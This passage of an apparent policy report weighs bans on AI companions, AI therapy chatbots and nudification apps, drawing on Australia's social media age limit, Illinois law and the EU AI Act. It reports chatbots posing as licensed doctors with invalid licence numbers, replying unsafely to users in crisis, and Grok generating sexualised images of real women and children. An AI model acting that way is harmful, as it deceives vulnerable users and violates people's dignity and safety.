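| They opened a new account after losing one | 8.5% |
| They used a VPN, which hides a user's location | 7.4% |

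The most common reason involved no evasion, and the next required only a false age. Few children used more elaborate methods, and eSafety suggested this was because they rarely needed to. If platforms checked everyone's age, more children would probably borrow documents or use VPNs. In a survey by the Molly Rose Foundation, a British charity, about 70% of the 12- to 15-year-olds still using restricted platforms said the limit was easy to get round, according to The Independent's *The huge number of under-16s still using social media in Australia* (2026).

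Checking the account holder's age does not stop children with no account of their own from using someone else's. In the study by Barnes and colleagues, between 9% and 29% of children reported using someone else's account, and 15% to 19% reported using a fake one, according to the University of Newcastle's *Australia’s social media age restrictions show limited early impact, new research finds* (2026).

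Platforms made some of these routes easier. At least one platform invited users who had said they were under 16 to take an age check in case they had made a mistake. Fourteen- and fifteen-year-olds were then likely to try a face check, which is least reliable at about their age. Most platforms did not use outside age checks at signup. Parents who reported their own child's account sometimes had to prove the relationship, for instance with a lawyer's letter.

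An editorial published with the Barnes study argued that researchers should separate a policy's effect from how companies carry it out. That is fair, because the early results provide little evidence of what a well-enforced limit could do. But legislators considering a ban on AI companions should take the poor implementation seriously. Australia passed its law a year before it took effect, and the platforms included some of the world's richest companies, so the maker of a small companion app may enforce a ban even less well.

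### Where children spent their time instead

The share of children who used messaging services at least daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3%, and the share who played online games every day rose from 26.4% to 29.0%. Use of Pinterest, which eSafety had not listed as restricted, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%. But Reddit, which was restricted, also gained young users, so not all of these changes were attempts to evade the law. eSafety had no comparison group in another country, and some of the changes may be normal between November and April.

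There was no statistically significant change in how often children used AI chatbots, assistants or companions. This is only weak evidence that children who lose social media will not turn to chatbots, because most children with accounts had kept them and so had little need of a replacement. The result is also a poor guide to what would happen if Pip disappeared, since another chatbot is a much closer substitute for Pip than for Instagram.

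Social media bans have an advantage that companion bans lack. People use Instagram partly because their friends do, so each child who leaves makes it slightly less attractive to the rest. The share of Australian children who agreed that most people their age use social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, which may make the age limit easier to sustain. Teenagers don't need their friends to be there to chat with a companion like Pip, so it remains just as appealing when their classmates stop using it.

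### Enforcement against the platforms

Platforms that fail to take reasonable steps risk civil penalties of up to A$49.5 million. By March, eSafety had issued 23 legal demands for information and was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. It hoped to decide on enforcement in at least some of these cases by mid-2026.

Proving a breach is slow because a platform does not break the law merely by having young users. eSafety must show which steps were available, how effective and costly they were, and which ones the platform took. Under the binary options ban, a single sale to a retail client was a breach. The "reasonable steps" test requires much more proof, but it is fairer to a company that children deceive.

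In June the Australian government announced that it would double the maximum penalty to A$99 million and let eSafety demand evidence from third parties such as app stores (AdNews, *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban*, 2026). In October Bloomberg reported that the government planned to sue Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube (cited in Hutchinson, *Australia prepares to sue social platforms over age violations*, 2026). eSafety was still investigating those platforms in early December (Smalley, *Under pressure from Australia*, 2026).

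The law also faces two challenges in Australia's High Court, which began hearing them on 3 November (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*). A rights group argues that the law violates the freedom of political communication implied in Australia's constitution. Reddit has concerns about privacy and political expression, and says it does not belong in the same category as the other platforms. A ban on AI companions would invite similar arguments from the makers of homework tutors and games.

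### How the routes compare with binary options

Evasion of the binary options bans took three main forms, each of which has a close equivalent for age limits.

| Route | Binary options | Age limits | How common among minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| False status | Investors wrongly accepted as professionals | Minors wrongly accepted as old enough | 37% of Australian children who kept accounts had a listed age of 16 or over |
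| Foreign supply | Offshore brokers | Apps based abroad, or a connection that appears to come from abroad | 7% of those children used a VPN |
| Substitution | CFDs and other speculative products | For companions, general-purpose chatbots | No significant change in AI use after Australia's limit on social media |

Passing as old enough to use a product is much easier than passing as a professional investor. Few investors became professional clients, but a child often only had to state an age. In both cases, the company that judges the claim may earn more by accepting it, so a regulator has to test the company's checks as well as its written policy.

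Foreign apps are also harder to stop than foreign brokers. A broker needs the client's deposit, which leaves a bank record, while a companion app can be free. A government can order app stores to remove an app, but the stores cannot remove a website. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* notes that users find it much harder to move an Apple or Google account to another country than to visit a website through a VPN. Age checks in the app store would therefore be harder to avoid than checks on a website, at least for a child who wants an app.

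General-purpose chatbots are a harder problem than either, because they are a legal substitute that teenagers often already have on their phones. Binary options clients who moved to CFDs, by contrast, had to learn a different product.

### Companions with no seller

Open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, also pose a problem for age limits that binary options regulators did not face. A person can run a small one on a laptop or a good phone without an internet connection, and give it a name, a personality and a record of past conversations.

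A binary option requires a counterparty who promises to pay the payout. A regulator can fine that counterparty, revoke its licence or at least trace a payment. An AI companion that runs on the user's own device needs no other party once it has been downloaded. The user has no account that could be closed, and no company checks the user's age. The developer may have published only a general model, which the user then turned into a companion.

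Governments could act earlier by requiring age checks on websites that distribute models, or on apps that make them easy to run. These apps matter most for enforcement because they would let teenagers with no technical skill run AI companions on their own devices, and because they usually have an identifiable maker. But people can copy a model as easily as any other file, so these measures would not affect copies already in circulation. A ban on publishing model weights would go further, but it would also hinder researchers and businesses that use the same models for other work.

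The Australian surveys do not show how many minors use companions of this kind, because eSafety asked about all AI chatbots, assistants and companions together. Few minors would probably switch to one after a ban while there are easier ways around it. Half of the Australian children who kept their accounts did so because nobody had asked their age, and few used a VPN.

The teenagers who did make the effort might be the ones most attached to their companions. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can detect signs of a crisis, fix a dangerous fault and answer a regulator's questions. If a fifteen-year-old replaced Pip with a model running on their own laptop, no company could do any of these things.

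## AI therapy: the Illinois ban

Illinois avoided the problem of age checks by banning AI therapy for everyone. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 1 August 2025, and it took effect immediately. It extends therapist licensing to software, so an app's legality depends on whether it provides therapy, a service that nobody defined with software in mind.

### What the law forbids

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* prohibits anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public in Illinois, expressly including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act defines therapy as services "provided to diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioural health.

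The Act also restricts licensed professionals, such as psychologists, social workers and counsellors. They may not let AI do any of the following:

- make therapeutic decisions independently;
- communicate therapeutically with clients, which includes comforting someone in distress;
- produce treatment plans or recommendations that the professional has not reviewed and approved;
- detect emotions or mental states.

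The rule on communication bars a therapist from letting a chatbot treat a client, even if the therapist reads every message. A company therefore cannot make a therapy chatbot legal by hiring therapists to supervise it.

Therapists may still use AI to schedule appointments, handle billing, keep notes, find trends in anonymised data and look up outside help for a client. If they record or transcribe sessions, they need the client's written consent before using AI for tasks such as note-taking. A clause in general terms of use does not count as consent.

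The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support from people who have had similar problems, and public self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. It does not exempt research or products that have done well in a clinical trial.

The Act's definition of "licensed professionals" leaves out physicians, which seems to be a drafting mistake, since a literal reading would stop psychiatrists from offering therapy. Legislators presumably meant to have the medical licensing laws govern doctors, but then it is unclear whether the Act's limits on AI apply to psychiatrists.

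The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation (IDFPR) enforces the Act. After a hearing, it can impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances. Legislators passed the Act unanimously, according to IDFPR (2025). The Act includes a statement of purpose but no findings about harm.

### How Nevada and Utah differ

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025), in force since July 2025, bars AI companies from claiming or implying that their systems can provide professional mental health care. It also bars them from offering a system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as such care if a person did it. Public schools may not use AI to do the mental health work of a counsellor, psychologist or social worker. The maximum penalty is $15,000 per violation.

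Utah allows therapy chatbots but regulates them. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) requires a chatbot to disclose that it is AI before first use, after a seven-day absence and whenever the user asks. Companies may not sell what users type or use it to target most advertisements, and they can be fined up to $2,500 per violation.

Utah also gives companies a reason to take precautions. A company accused of practising therapy without a licence has a defence if it has written and followed a detailed safety policy, even if it has not proved that its chatbot improves anyone's health. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*, the policy must describe how licensed professionals helped to develop the chatbot and how the company regularly tests it. The company must also file the policy with the state's consumer protection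 division (Lopopolo, 2026, *U.S. states are all over the map*).

Seven states had banned AI therapy chatbots by November 2026, according to *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026). The total depends on what counts as a ban, since it includes Tennessee, whose law only forbids advertising an AI system as a qualified mental health professional (Moen, 2026, *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*). Rhode Island copied the structure of the Illinois law almost word for word. California's governor vetoed the state's AI therapy bill, according to The Professions Cloud's *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (2026).

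### The same advice under another label

Suppose an app asks a user who fears being fired to write down the thought, list the evidence against it and replace it with a more balanced one. This exercise is standard in cognitive behavioural therapy and appears in many self-help books. The table shows how the three laws would probably treat four products that offer it.

| Product | Illinois | Nevada | Utah |
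|---|---|---|---|
| App sold as an AI therapist | Banned | Banned | Allowed, with duties |
| The same app sold as "self-care" | Unclear | Unclear | Allowed, probably with duties |
| General-purpose chatbot that suggests the exercise when asked | Probably outside the ban | Probably outside the ban | Allowed, unclear whether duties apply |
| App that a therapist supervises | Banned | Banned | Allowed, with duties |

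The self-care version is the hardest case. In Illinois, its maker could rely on the exemption for self-help materials, but a chatbot that answers each user individually is not much like a book. Illinois's definition of therapy also includes services that "improve" mental health, which many wellness apps promise to do. Nevada's exemption protects advertising and other statements about self-help products, but does not clearly protect an app that a company has specifically programmed to do a therapist's work.

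Utah's definition depends less on the label. It covers a chatbot that holds therapy-like conversations if its maker says it can treat or help manage a mental health condition, or if a reasonable person would believe it can. A company could not avoid the definition just by deleting the word "therapist" from its website.

A product's name may matter much more in Illinois than it did under the binary options ban, because an app's advertised purpose is part of the evidence that it offers therapy. The Daily Herald's *Illinois bans AI therapy as some states begin to scrutinize chatbots* quoted Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, asking whether companies could comply just by adding disclaimers. Mario Treto Jr., head of the Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation, declined to discuss examples.

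The company behind Ash, an AI therapy app, blocked users in Illinois and urged them to email their legislators, according to *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda* (Shastri, 2025). In its message to users, the company complained that the state had banned apps like Ash while leaving unregulated chatbots free to cause harm.

Earkick, whose chatbot looks like a cartoon panda, stayed in Illinois. The company at first avoided the word "therapist", but adopted it after users put it in their reviews, so that the app would appear in searches. In September 2025 it changed its website's description of the panda from "empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care". A list in ClearHealthCosts (2026) still described the panda as a way to "track and improve your mental health", and "improve" is one of the verbs in the Illinois definition.

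These responses suggest that the ban removed at least one app that openly offered therapy but may have done little about similar apps with vaguer descriptions. Ash's remaining users could turn to ChatGPT, which many people already use for emotional support. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told the Daily Herald that she saw no way to stop them.

### Enforcement so far

IDFPR investigates complaints about AI through the same process it uses for unlicensed therapists. By early December 2026, no penalty or named case under the Act seems to have become public. This could mean that companies are complying, that users are not complaining, or that investigations are still under way. A user who likes an app has little reason to report it, and one who is harmed may not know the app is illegal.

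Pennsylvania has been more active without a new law. In May 2026 it sued Character.AI for practising medicine without a licence. According to Lopopolo, a state investigator posing as a patient had found a character called Emilie that presented itself as a psychiatrist, gave an invalid licence number and offered to assess whether medication might help.

The lawsuit did not quickly change the rest of the market. A month later, a reporter got chatbots on five other sites, including Replika and Nomi.AI, to give false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers (White, 2026, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors*). On some sites, the reporter had to help create the fake doctor by first writing a description of the character.

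Existing licensing law may therefore be enough to deal with chatbots presented as doctors. A ban like Illinois's is needed mainly for products that are clearly labeled as software but marketed as a treatment for depression. Whether to ban those products depends on whether they work.

### What the Therabot trial found

In March 2025 a team at Dartmouth College published the first known randomised trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment. The researchers had trained the chatbot, Therabot, on examples they wrote of how a therapist using proven methods would respond.

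The 210 adults in the trial had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly chose 106 to get access to Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The table shows the average change in symptom scores after eight weeks. Each row uses a different scale, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Symptoms | Therabot | Waiting list | Difference |
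|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | −7.9 | −4.2 | −3.7 |
| Anxiety | −3.2 | −1.1 | −2.1 |
| Eating-disorder risk | −10.2 | −3.7 | −6.5 |

The depression scale runs from 0 to 27, so a difference of 3.7 points is substantial. But people on the waiting list also improved, by 4.2 points, which was more than half the Therabot group's improvement. People often join a trial when they feel especially bad and then recover somewhat without treatment. A company that reported only its own users' progress would make its chatbot look about twice as effective as it was.

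A waiting list is a fairly weak comparison. The people on it know they are getting nothing, while Therabot users expect help and have something new to do each day. The trial can't separate the effects of that expectation and activity from the benefit of the therapy itself. It also did not compare Therabot with a human therapist, although users rated their relationship with it about as highly as people usually rate theirs with a therapist.

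Staff monitored every Therabot conversation and stepped in when a reply was harmful or departed from proven methods, so the results apply to a chatbot with human supervision. Users spent an average of about six hours with Therabot, or more than 600 hours in total. A million equally active users would produce about six million hours of conversation, which no clinic could afford to monitor in the same way.

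The trial was also too small to rule out rare harms. Even if none of 106 users suffers serious harm, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.8%, because at that rate a group of this size would still have about a 5% chance of seeing no cases:

(1 − 0.028)¹⁰⁶ ≈ 0.05

Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 in the same way would require about 3,000 users with no cases. Nicholas Jacobson, whose laboratory led the research, told Shastri that larger studies were needed and that the field should be much more cautious.

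### Unsafe replies to people in crisis

Other studies from 2025 found much worse behaviour. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, reported that chatbots could encourage users to do harmful things. One recommended methamphetamine to an imaginary person with an addiction. Jared Moore, a researcher at Stanford University, tested chatbots with prompts that simulated mental health problems. When a user wrote that they had just lost their job and asked which New York bridges were taller than 25 metres, several chatbots simply listed bridges.

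A human therapist would notice that the job loss and the bridges might be connected. The SAFE-Teen test showed that chatbots still had trouble making such connections in 2026.

These findings are compatible with the Therabot trial, because the tests measured how chatbots handle dangerous moments, while the trial measured whether supervised users felt better after several weeks. A product could help most users and still fail the few who are suicidal. A good average result would not excuse that failure, because a human therapist has to help patients feel better and also handle dangerous moments.

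The Illinois ban also fits the evidence poorly because it probably does not cover the general-purpose chatbots behind the SAFE-Teen failures, but does cover the purpose-built product that produced the most promising results. This does not show that specialised apps are safe. Wright told Shastri that well-designed chatbots with expert input and human monitoring could help people before they reach a crisis, but that no such product was on the market.

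### What the ban gives up

The harm from the ban depends on what people do instead. Suppose 1,000 people in Illinois with depression would have used a chatbot as effective as Therabot. If they all see a therapist, they lose little. If they stay on a waiting list, they miss out on an average improvement of 3.7 points. If they confide in a general-purpose chatbot, they may be better or worse off than with no help.

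Without AI therapy, many people would probably not see a therapist. According to the U.S. Food and Drug Administration's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), 57.8 million American adults have a mental illness, and many don't get consistent treatment. The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, argues in *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* that the ban could deny residents a safe and effective treatment.

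Kyle Hillman, who lobbied for the Illinois and Nevada bills through the National Association of Social Workers, rejects the argument that a shortage of therapists justifies therapy chatbots. He told Shastri that not everyone who feels sad needs a therapist, and that offering a bot to people with serious problems was not a solution to a staff shortage. His association's members have a financial interest in the ban because they compete with therapy apps. But he is right that the shortage does not make an untested chatbot a good treatment.

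The ban probably does little harm now, because no company has shown that an unsupervised chatbot treats depression safely. It will do more harm if a company shows this. Jacobson objects that Illinois gave developers no clear way to present such evidence. The ban also has no end date, so it would stay in force after a successful trial until legislators amended the law.

### Review by the FDA

When a treatment might be useful or dangerous, medicines regulators already forbid its sale until the company proves that it works and is reasonably safe. The FDA does this for many medical devices, including some software.

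By November 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, but none for mental health. It had authorised fewer than twenty digital mental health devices of any kind, typically for use on prescription. Most mental health apps were sold as wellness products that the agency had never reviewed.

The FDA has much the same labelling problem as Illinois, because its power depends on what the maker intends a product to do. Software meant to treat depression is a medical device, but software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease is not. A panda chatbot marketed for "self care" can therefore escape both the therapy ban and device review.

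On 6 November 2025 the FDA asked its outside advisers how it should judge a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with depression. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the advisers saw benefits, especially for patients in rural areas. They wanted a clinician to examine each patient first and agree a plan in case symptoms got worse. They also wanted companies to count missed warning signs and adverse events, and thought that waiting lists, which the Therabot trial used as its comparison, "may not be ideal" for that purpose.

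The advisers were more worried about a version sold without a prescription, particularly for moderate or severe depression. They wanted independent researchers to run long, high-quality trials, and suggested that a chatbot working alone might have to do as well as one with human involvement. For children, they called for large trials and separate designs for each age group.

The meeting did not change the rules. The FDA had described its background paper as for discussion only, and the committee's chair said the meeting would not focus on broadly available generative AI tools, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025).

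### Would an exemption for proven products work?

Illinois could keep its ban but exempt any chatbot that the FDA had authorised to treat a specific condition. The EU similarly exempted some long-term binary options from its ban. Illinois would also have to change its rules for therapists, who otherwise could not let an authorised chatbot talk to their clients.

Judging by the FDA's figures for November 2025, this exemption would have let in no products, so it would have weakened the ban very little. But it would have given developers a reason to run good trials, because a successful trial could open the Illinois market to them. It would also have spared IDFPR, which licenses people, from having to judge clinical evidence about software.

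An exempt chatbot would be harder to supervise than an exempt binary option because a company can replace the AI model behind a chatbot overnight, whereas the terms of a 90-day contract stay the same until it expires. A trial of the old version might then provide little evidence about the new one. The exemption would have to apply to a particular version and require new tests after any major change, as well as continued reporting of suicide attempts and other serious harm. Since even a large trial can miss rare harms, regulators could first limit the chatbot to a few thousand patients under a clinician's care.

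The exemption would also fail if companies could easily operate without it. A developer that pays for years of trials has to compete with free general-purpose chatbots and with wellness apps that offer similar conversations without trials. If Earkick can stay in Illinois by changing a few words on its website, a rival has little commercial reason to prove that its app works. For an exemption for proven products to reward companies that do the research, Illinois would probably need a test like Utah's, based on what a reasonable user would believe the app can do.

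## Nudification apps: the EU ban

Nudification apps make fake nude or sexual images of real people. Unlike an AI therapist, which might help its user, these apps harm someone else, usually a woman or girl who never agreed to take part. The EU has banned them since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

The ban is in Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Article 5 lists illegal AI practices, such as social scoring and some kinds of manipulation. The original list of eight took effect on 2 February 2025, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025). In 2026 legislators added two entries, one on intimate images made without consent and one on child sexual abuse material.

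### What Article 5 forbids

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans marketing, putting into service or using AI to create or alter "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material of an identifiable natural person's intimate parts". The ban also covers realistic material that shows such a person in sexually explicit activities. It does not apply if the person's consent is "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit".

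Intimate parts include the genitals, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. An image counts as realistic if the person looks believable, even if the setting is absurd or the fake body looks nothing like the real one.

Consent must be for the particular image. A woman who posts a beach photograph has not agreed to a nude version of it. A company that sells an app for making intimate images must have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent. A checkbox where the uploader claims to have permission would presumably not be enough, because the uploader may not be the person depicted.

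The ban's entry on child sexual abuse material applies regardless of consent. Its only exceptions are for activities that national law permits, such as police investigations and tests of whether a system complies with the ban.

| Use of AI | Does the ban on intimate images cover it? |
|---|---|
| An app sold for undressing photographs of strangers | Yes |
| An app that makes nude images only of adults who have verifiably consented | No |
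| A realistic picture that puts a colleague in a bikini | No, if it exposes no intimate parts |
| A nude cartoon of a politician | No |
| Brightening an existing nude photograph | No |
| Removing the remaining clothes from a partly nude photograph | Yes, without consent |

Nudification apps are easier to define than companion chatbots, because the definition depends on what a picture shows. But a regulator cannot tell from the picture whether the person in it consented.

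### Purpose-built apps and general image generators

The ban applies to a provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, in two situations. The first is when the system is intended to make the forbidden material. This is a product-category ban, because such an app is illegal whatever precautions the provider takes.

In the second case, the system has another purpose, but ordinary users could foreseeably and repeatedly use it to make the material without significant technical changes, and the company has not taken reasonable and adequate precautions. This works more like a safety standard, because the company can keep selling the product if it takes those precautions.

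The second test also makes relabelling less useful than it is under the Illinois therapy ban. If a company renamed its nudification app a "photo editor", the ban would still cover the app as long as users could easily digitally undress people with it.

A general-purpose image generator can stay outside the ban through measures such as:

- removing harmful material from the training data;
- training the model to refuse such requests;
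- filtering both requests and finished images;
- detecting abuse and acting on reports from the public.

The company does not have to use every measure, but those it chooses must match the state of the art and withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them. If users find a way past them, the company must take reasonable steps to correct the problem.

A single failure does not make a generator illegal, because the outcome must be reproducible, but the law sets no acceptable failure rate. Article 5 requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while the explanatory text accepts measures that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. A company might call its safeguards reliable if they stopped 99.9% of attempts to undress real people. But if users of a popular generator made 10 million attempts a year, 10,000 images would still get through.

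The Commission is consulting until 8 January 2027 on draft guidelines for the ban, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Companies therefore have to comply before they know how the Commission will interpret these words. Even the final guidelines will probably not settle their meaning, because the Commission's earlier guidelines on Article 5 were non-binding and left the final interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*.

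Developers of open-weight models cannot recall downloaded copies, so which corrections count as reasonable under the law depends on how a company released its system. Safeguards built in before release therefore matter more for these models.

### Private users and app stores

Article 5 of the AI Act restricts the use of nudification apps only by "deployers", a term that excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities. A magazine that made a fake nude of an actress would be a deployer, but a teenager who undressed a classmate's photograph to amuse friends would not. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) is therefore too broad in reporting that the ban also covers anyone who uses an app to make these images.

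In 2024 a Spanish youth court sentenced 15 minors to a year's probation for creating and spreading fake nudes of girls from schools in the town of Almendralejo. The EU ban would not have applied to those pupils, but it would now apply to the maker of the app they used.

Criminal law has to deal with private users. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise making such images and then publishing them, if this is likely to cause serious harm. It does not require them to punish someone who makes an image and keeps it private.

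The ban does not clearly cover app stores either. Article 5 forbids "placing on the market", which in the AI Act means supplying a system in the EU for the first time. The article does not mention advertising an app or listing one that another company made.

The Commission used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to put pressure on stores. On the ban's first day, it asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta whether nudification apps were available through their services and what they had done to stop them. *Intră în aplicare interzicerea aplicațiilor AI de „nudificare” în Uniunea Europeană* (Tătaru, 2026) reports that app stores are often the main way users find these apps. The requests do not mean that any of these companies broke the law.

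### How the ban became law

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package to simplify the AI Act and postpone some of its duties. In March 2026 members of the European Parliament proposed adding a ban on nudification apps, according to the Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Negotiators for Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, reached a deal on 7 May (European Commission, *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*, 2026).

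Parliament approved the package in June by 423 votes to 57, and the Council adopted it on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026), but companies had until 2 December to comply with the new bans.

The whole process took just over a year, which is fast for EU legislation. The original list of banned practices took almost four years from proposal to application. Legislators saved time by adding the ban to a package they already wanted to pass before August, when many of the AI Act's duties would otherwise have begun. ESMA imposed its binary options ban by its own decision, without needing legislators, for three months at a time.

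The Commission cannot add a banned practice to the AI Act by itself, so any new ban needs another law. Article 97 lists the parts of the Act that the Commission may supplement or change through "delegated acts", which take effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission can use this power to add to the list of high-risk uses, for example, but not to change Article 5, which lists the banned practices.

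Article 112 requires the Commission to assess once a year whether the list of prohibited practices in Article 5 needs changing and to report its findings to Parliament and the Council. This duty lasts as long as the Commission's delegated powers, which run for five years from August 2024 and then renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

This arrangement protects companies from a sudden ban by officials, but the EU would be slow to respond to a new kind of harmful product if no suitable legislative package were already under negotiation. A mistaken ban is also harder to undo than one made under ESMA's temporary power, because a ban under Article 5 stays in force until legislators repeal it.

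### What legislators knew about the harm

ESMA had to publish its evidence on client losses, but the Regulation gives no estimate of how many people use nudification apps, how many victims there are or how many of those victims are children. It describes non-consensual intimate material as sexual violence, mainly against women, that can cause lasting psychological harm.

Kitson (2026) reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that up to 95% of online deepfakes are non-consensual pornography and that 99% of deepfake pornography targets women. The second figure is good evidence about who the victims are, but neither shows how many there are. Counts of online material also miss images that people share only in private chats.

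Other organisations had published better evidence of the scale of nudification. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, studied 85 nudification websites in 2025 and estimated that they had an average of 18.5 million visitors a month. This is not an estimate of the number of victims, because some visitors may only have been curious, while others may have made dozens of images.

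Thorn, an American child-protection group, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in the United States for a 2025 report. One in 17 said they had been the victim of a deepfake nude. The true rate could be higher, because some victims never find out.

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, people on the social network X used Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress or sexualise women and children in photographs. The EU agreed to the ban after global outrage over these images, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI 'nudifier' apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026).

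The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It based this on a random sample of 20,000 from 4.6 million images. At that rate, only about 100 images in the sample appeared to show children, so chance alone could make the 23,000 figure about 20% too high or too low.

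The total of 3 million is a poor estimate of how many images the new ban would cover, because it included images of people in underwear or swimwear, and the researchers did not establish how many images showed real people who had not consented. In many of the requests that caused the outrage, users asked Grok to put a woman in a bikini. The ban does not cover such a picture if it exposes no intimate parts, so legislators left out much of the behaviour that had prompted them to act.

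The scandal showed that a general-purpose product could produce sexual images on a huge scale. X first limited image generation on its network to paying users, then in mid-January announced measures to stop Grok from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing. If a company can add safeguards within weeks of a scandal, it is reasonable to require them before release.

### Why legislators did not need a loss rate

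ESMA had to show that most people who bought binary options lost money before it could justify overriding their choice. A nudification app may give its buyer exactly what they wanted, because the person it harms is the one in the picture, who had no choice.

This removes the need for an average. If users make 100 nude images of people who have not consented, they commit 100 wrongs, even if some of those people never find out and others say they don't mind. The regulator still needs to know the app's main purpose, but it can often learn this from the maker's advertising. In *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (2025), Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues examined 20 popular nudification websites and found that most were explicitly for undressing women.

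Article 5 requires consent to the making of the image, not only to its publication, so it covers a fake nude that its maker never shows to anyone. People who think a private image harms nobody will find that too strict. But even they have good reason to support banning the sale of the apps, because a seller cannot know which customers will send the images to a whole school.

Milder rules also work badly for nudification apps. Tătaru reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that removing the images afterwards or being transparent about them was far from enough. A label identifying an image as AI-generated may stop viewers from thinking it is real, but they still see a sexual image of someone they know.

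The argument for a ban is much weaker for general-purpose image generators, because most people use them to make other things. Banning all of them would prevent some wrongs but would also take them away from many people who had done nothing wrong, so requiring safeguards is a sensible compromise. For companion chatbots, the main harm critics allege is to the user, so a regulator still needs evidence of how common and serious that harm is.

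### Fines and enforcement

A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

This matters because many nudification businesses are probably small. Indicator estimated that the 85 websites it examined might earn up to $36 million a year in total, or about $424,000 each on average. A firm whose only business was one average site could be fined at most about $30,000. An owner might treat that as a cost of doing business, so an order to withdraw the app would be a more serious threat than the fine.

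National market surveillance authorities, which check that products comply with EU law, are the main enforcers. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has sole responsibility for systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, and for systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. Grok probably falls into both categories. A national authority would handle a small app built on another company's model.

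The AI Office can inspect a company's premises in the EU, demand access to its AI systems and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover until it complies. If a national authority suspects a company that the AI Office supervises, it can ask the office to act. The office has up to four months to say whether it will, which is a long time for someone whose fake nude is spreading through a school. Victims can also complain to the authorities or ask a court to apply the ban.

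Neither route is much use against an anonymous seller. The AI Act applies to foreign companies that supply the EU market, but it may be as hard to enforce against them as the binary options ban was against offshore brokers.

### Earlier action in other countries

In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 popular nudification websites without needing a ban, using existing laws that included those on deepfake pornography and unfair competition. People had visited the sites more than 200 million times in the first half of that year. By June 2025 ten sites had closed or become inaccessible in California, according to Chiu's office.

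Three widely used nudification sites withdrew from Australia in late 2025 after eSafety took action against the company behind them. The sites had been receiving about 100,000 visits a month from Australians.

Britain has acted against both sellers and users. In November 2025 Ofcom, the communications regulator, fined the operator of a nudification site £50,000 for failing to check users' ages. Creating an intimate image of an adult without consent, even in private, has been a crime in England and Wales since February 2026. That law covers the individual users whom the EU ban leaves out. The British government also announced in December 2025 that it would ban the tools.

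App stores had rules against sexual content long before the EU ban. Yet in January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, found 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store that could undress people in photographs. Users had downloaded the apps more than 705 million times, though many were general image editors or face-swapping tools, so most of those downloads may have been for other purposes. Apple removed 28 apps after the group contacted it, and Google suspended others.

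These results mostly count sites and apps, not users or victims. Ten of 16 sites is a good result for one lawsuit, but Indicator still found 85 sites operating in 2025. The 16 sites received about 33 million visits a month in 2024. That figure is not directly comparable with Indicator's 18.5 million monthly visitors, because one visitor can make several visits.

Sellers can also come back under a new name, describe the app as something else or move to another country. In June 2025 Meta sued the company behind a group of nudification apps called CrushAI, accusing it of repeatedly getting round Meta's checks to place advertisements. There seems to be no published count of closed sites that have reappeared. Some users could switch to open-weight models.

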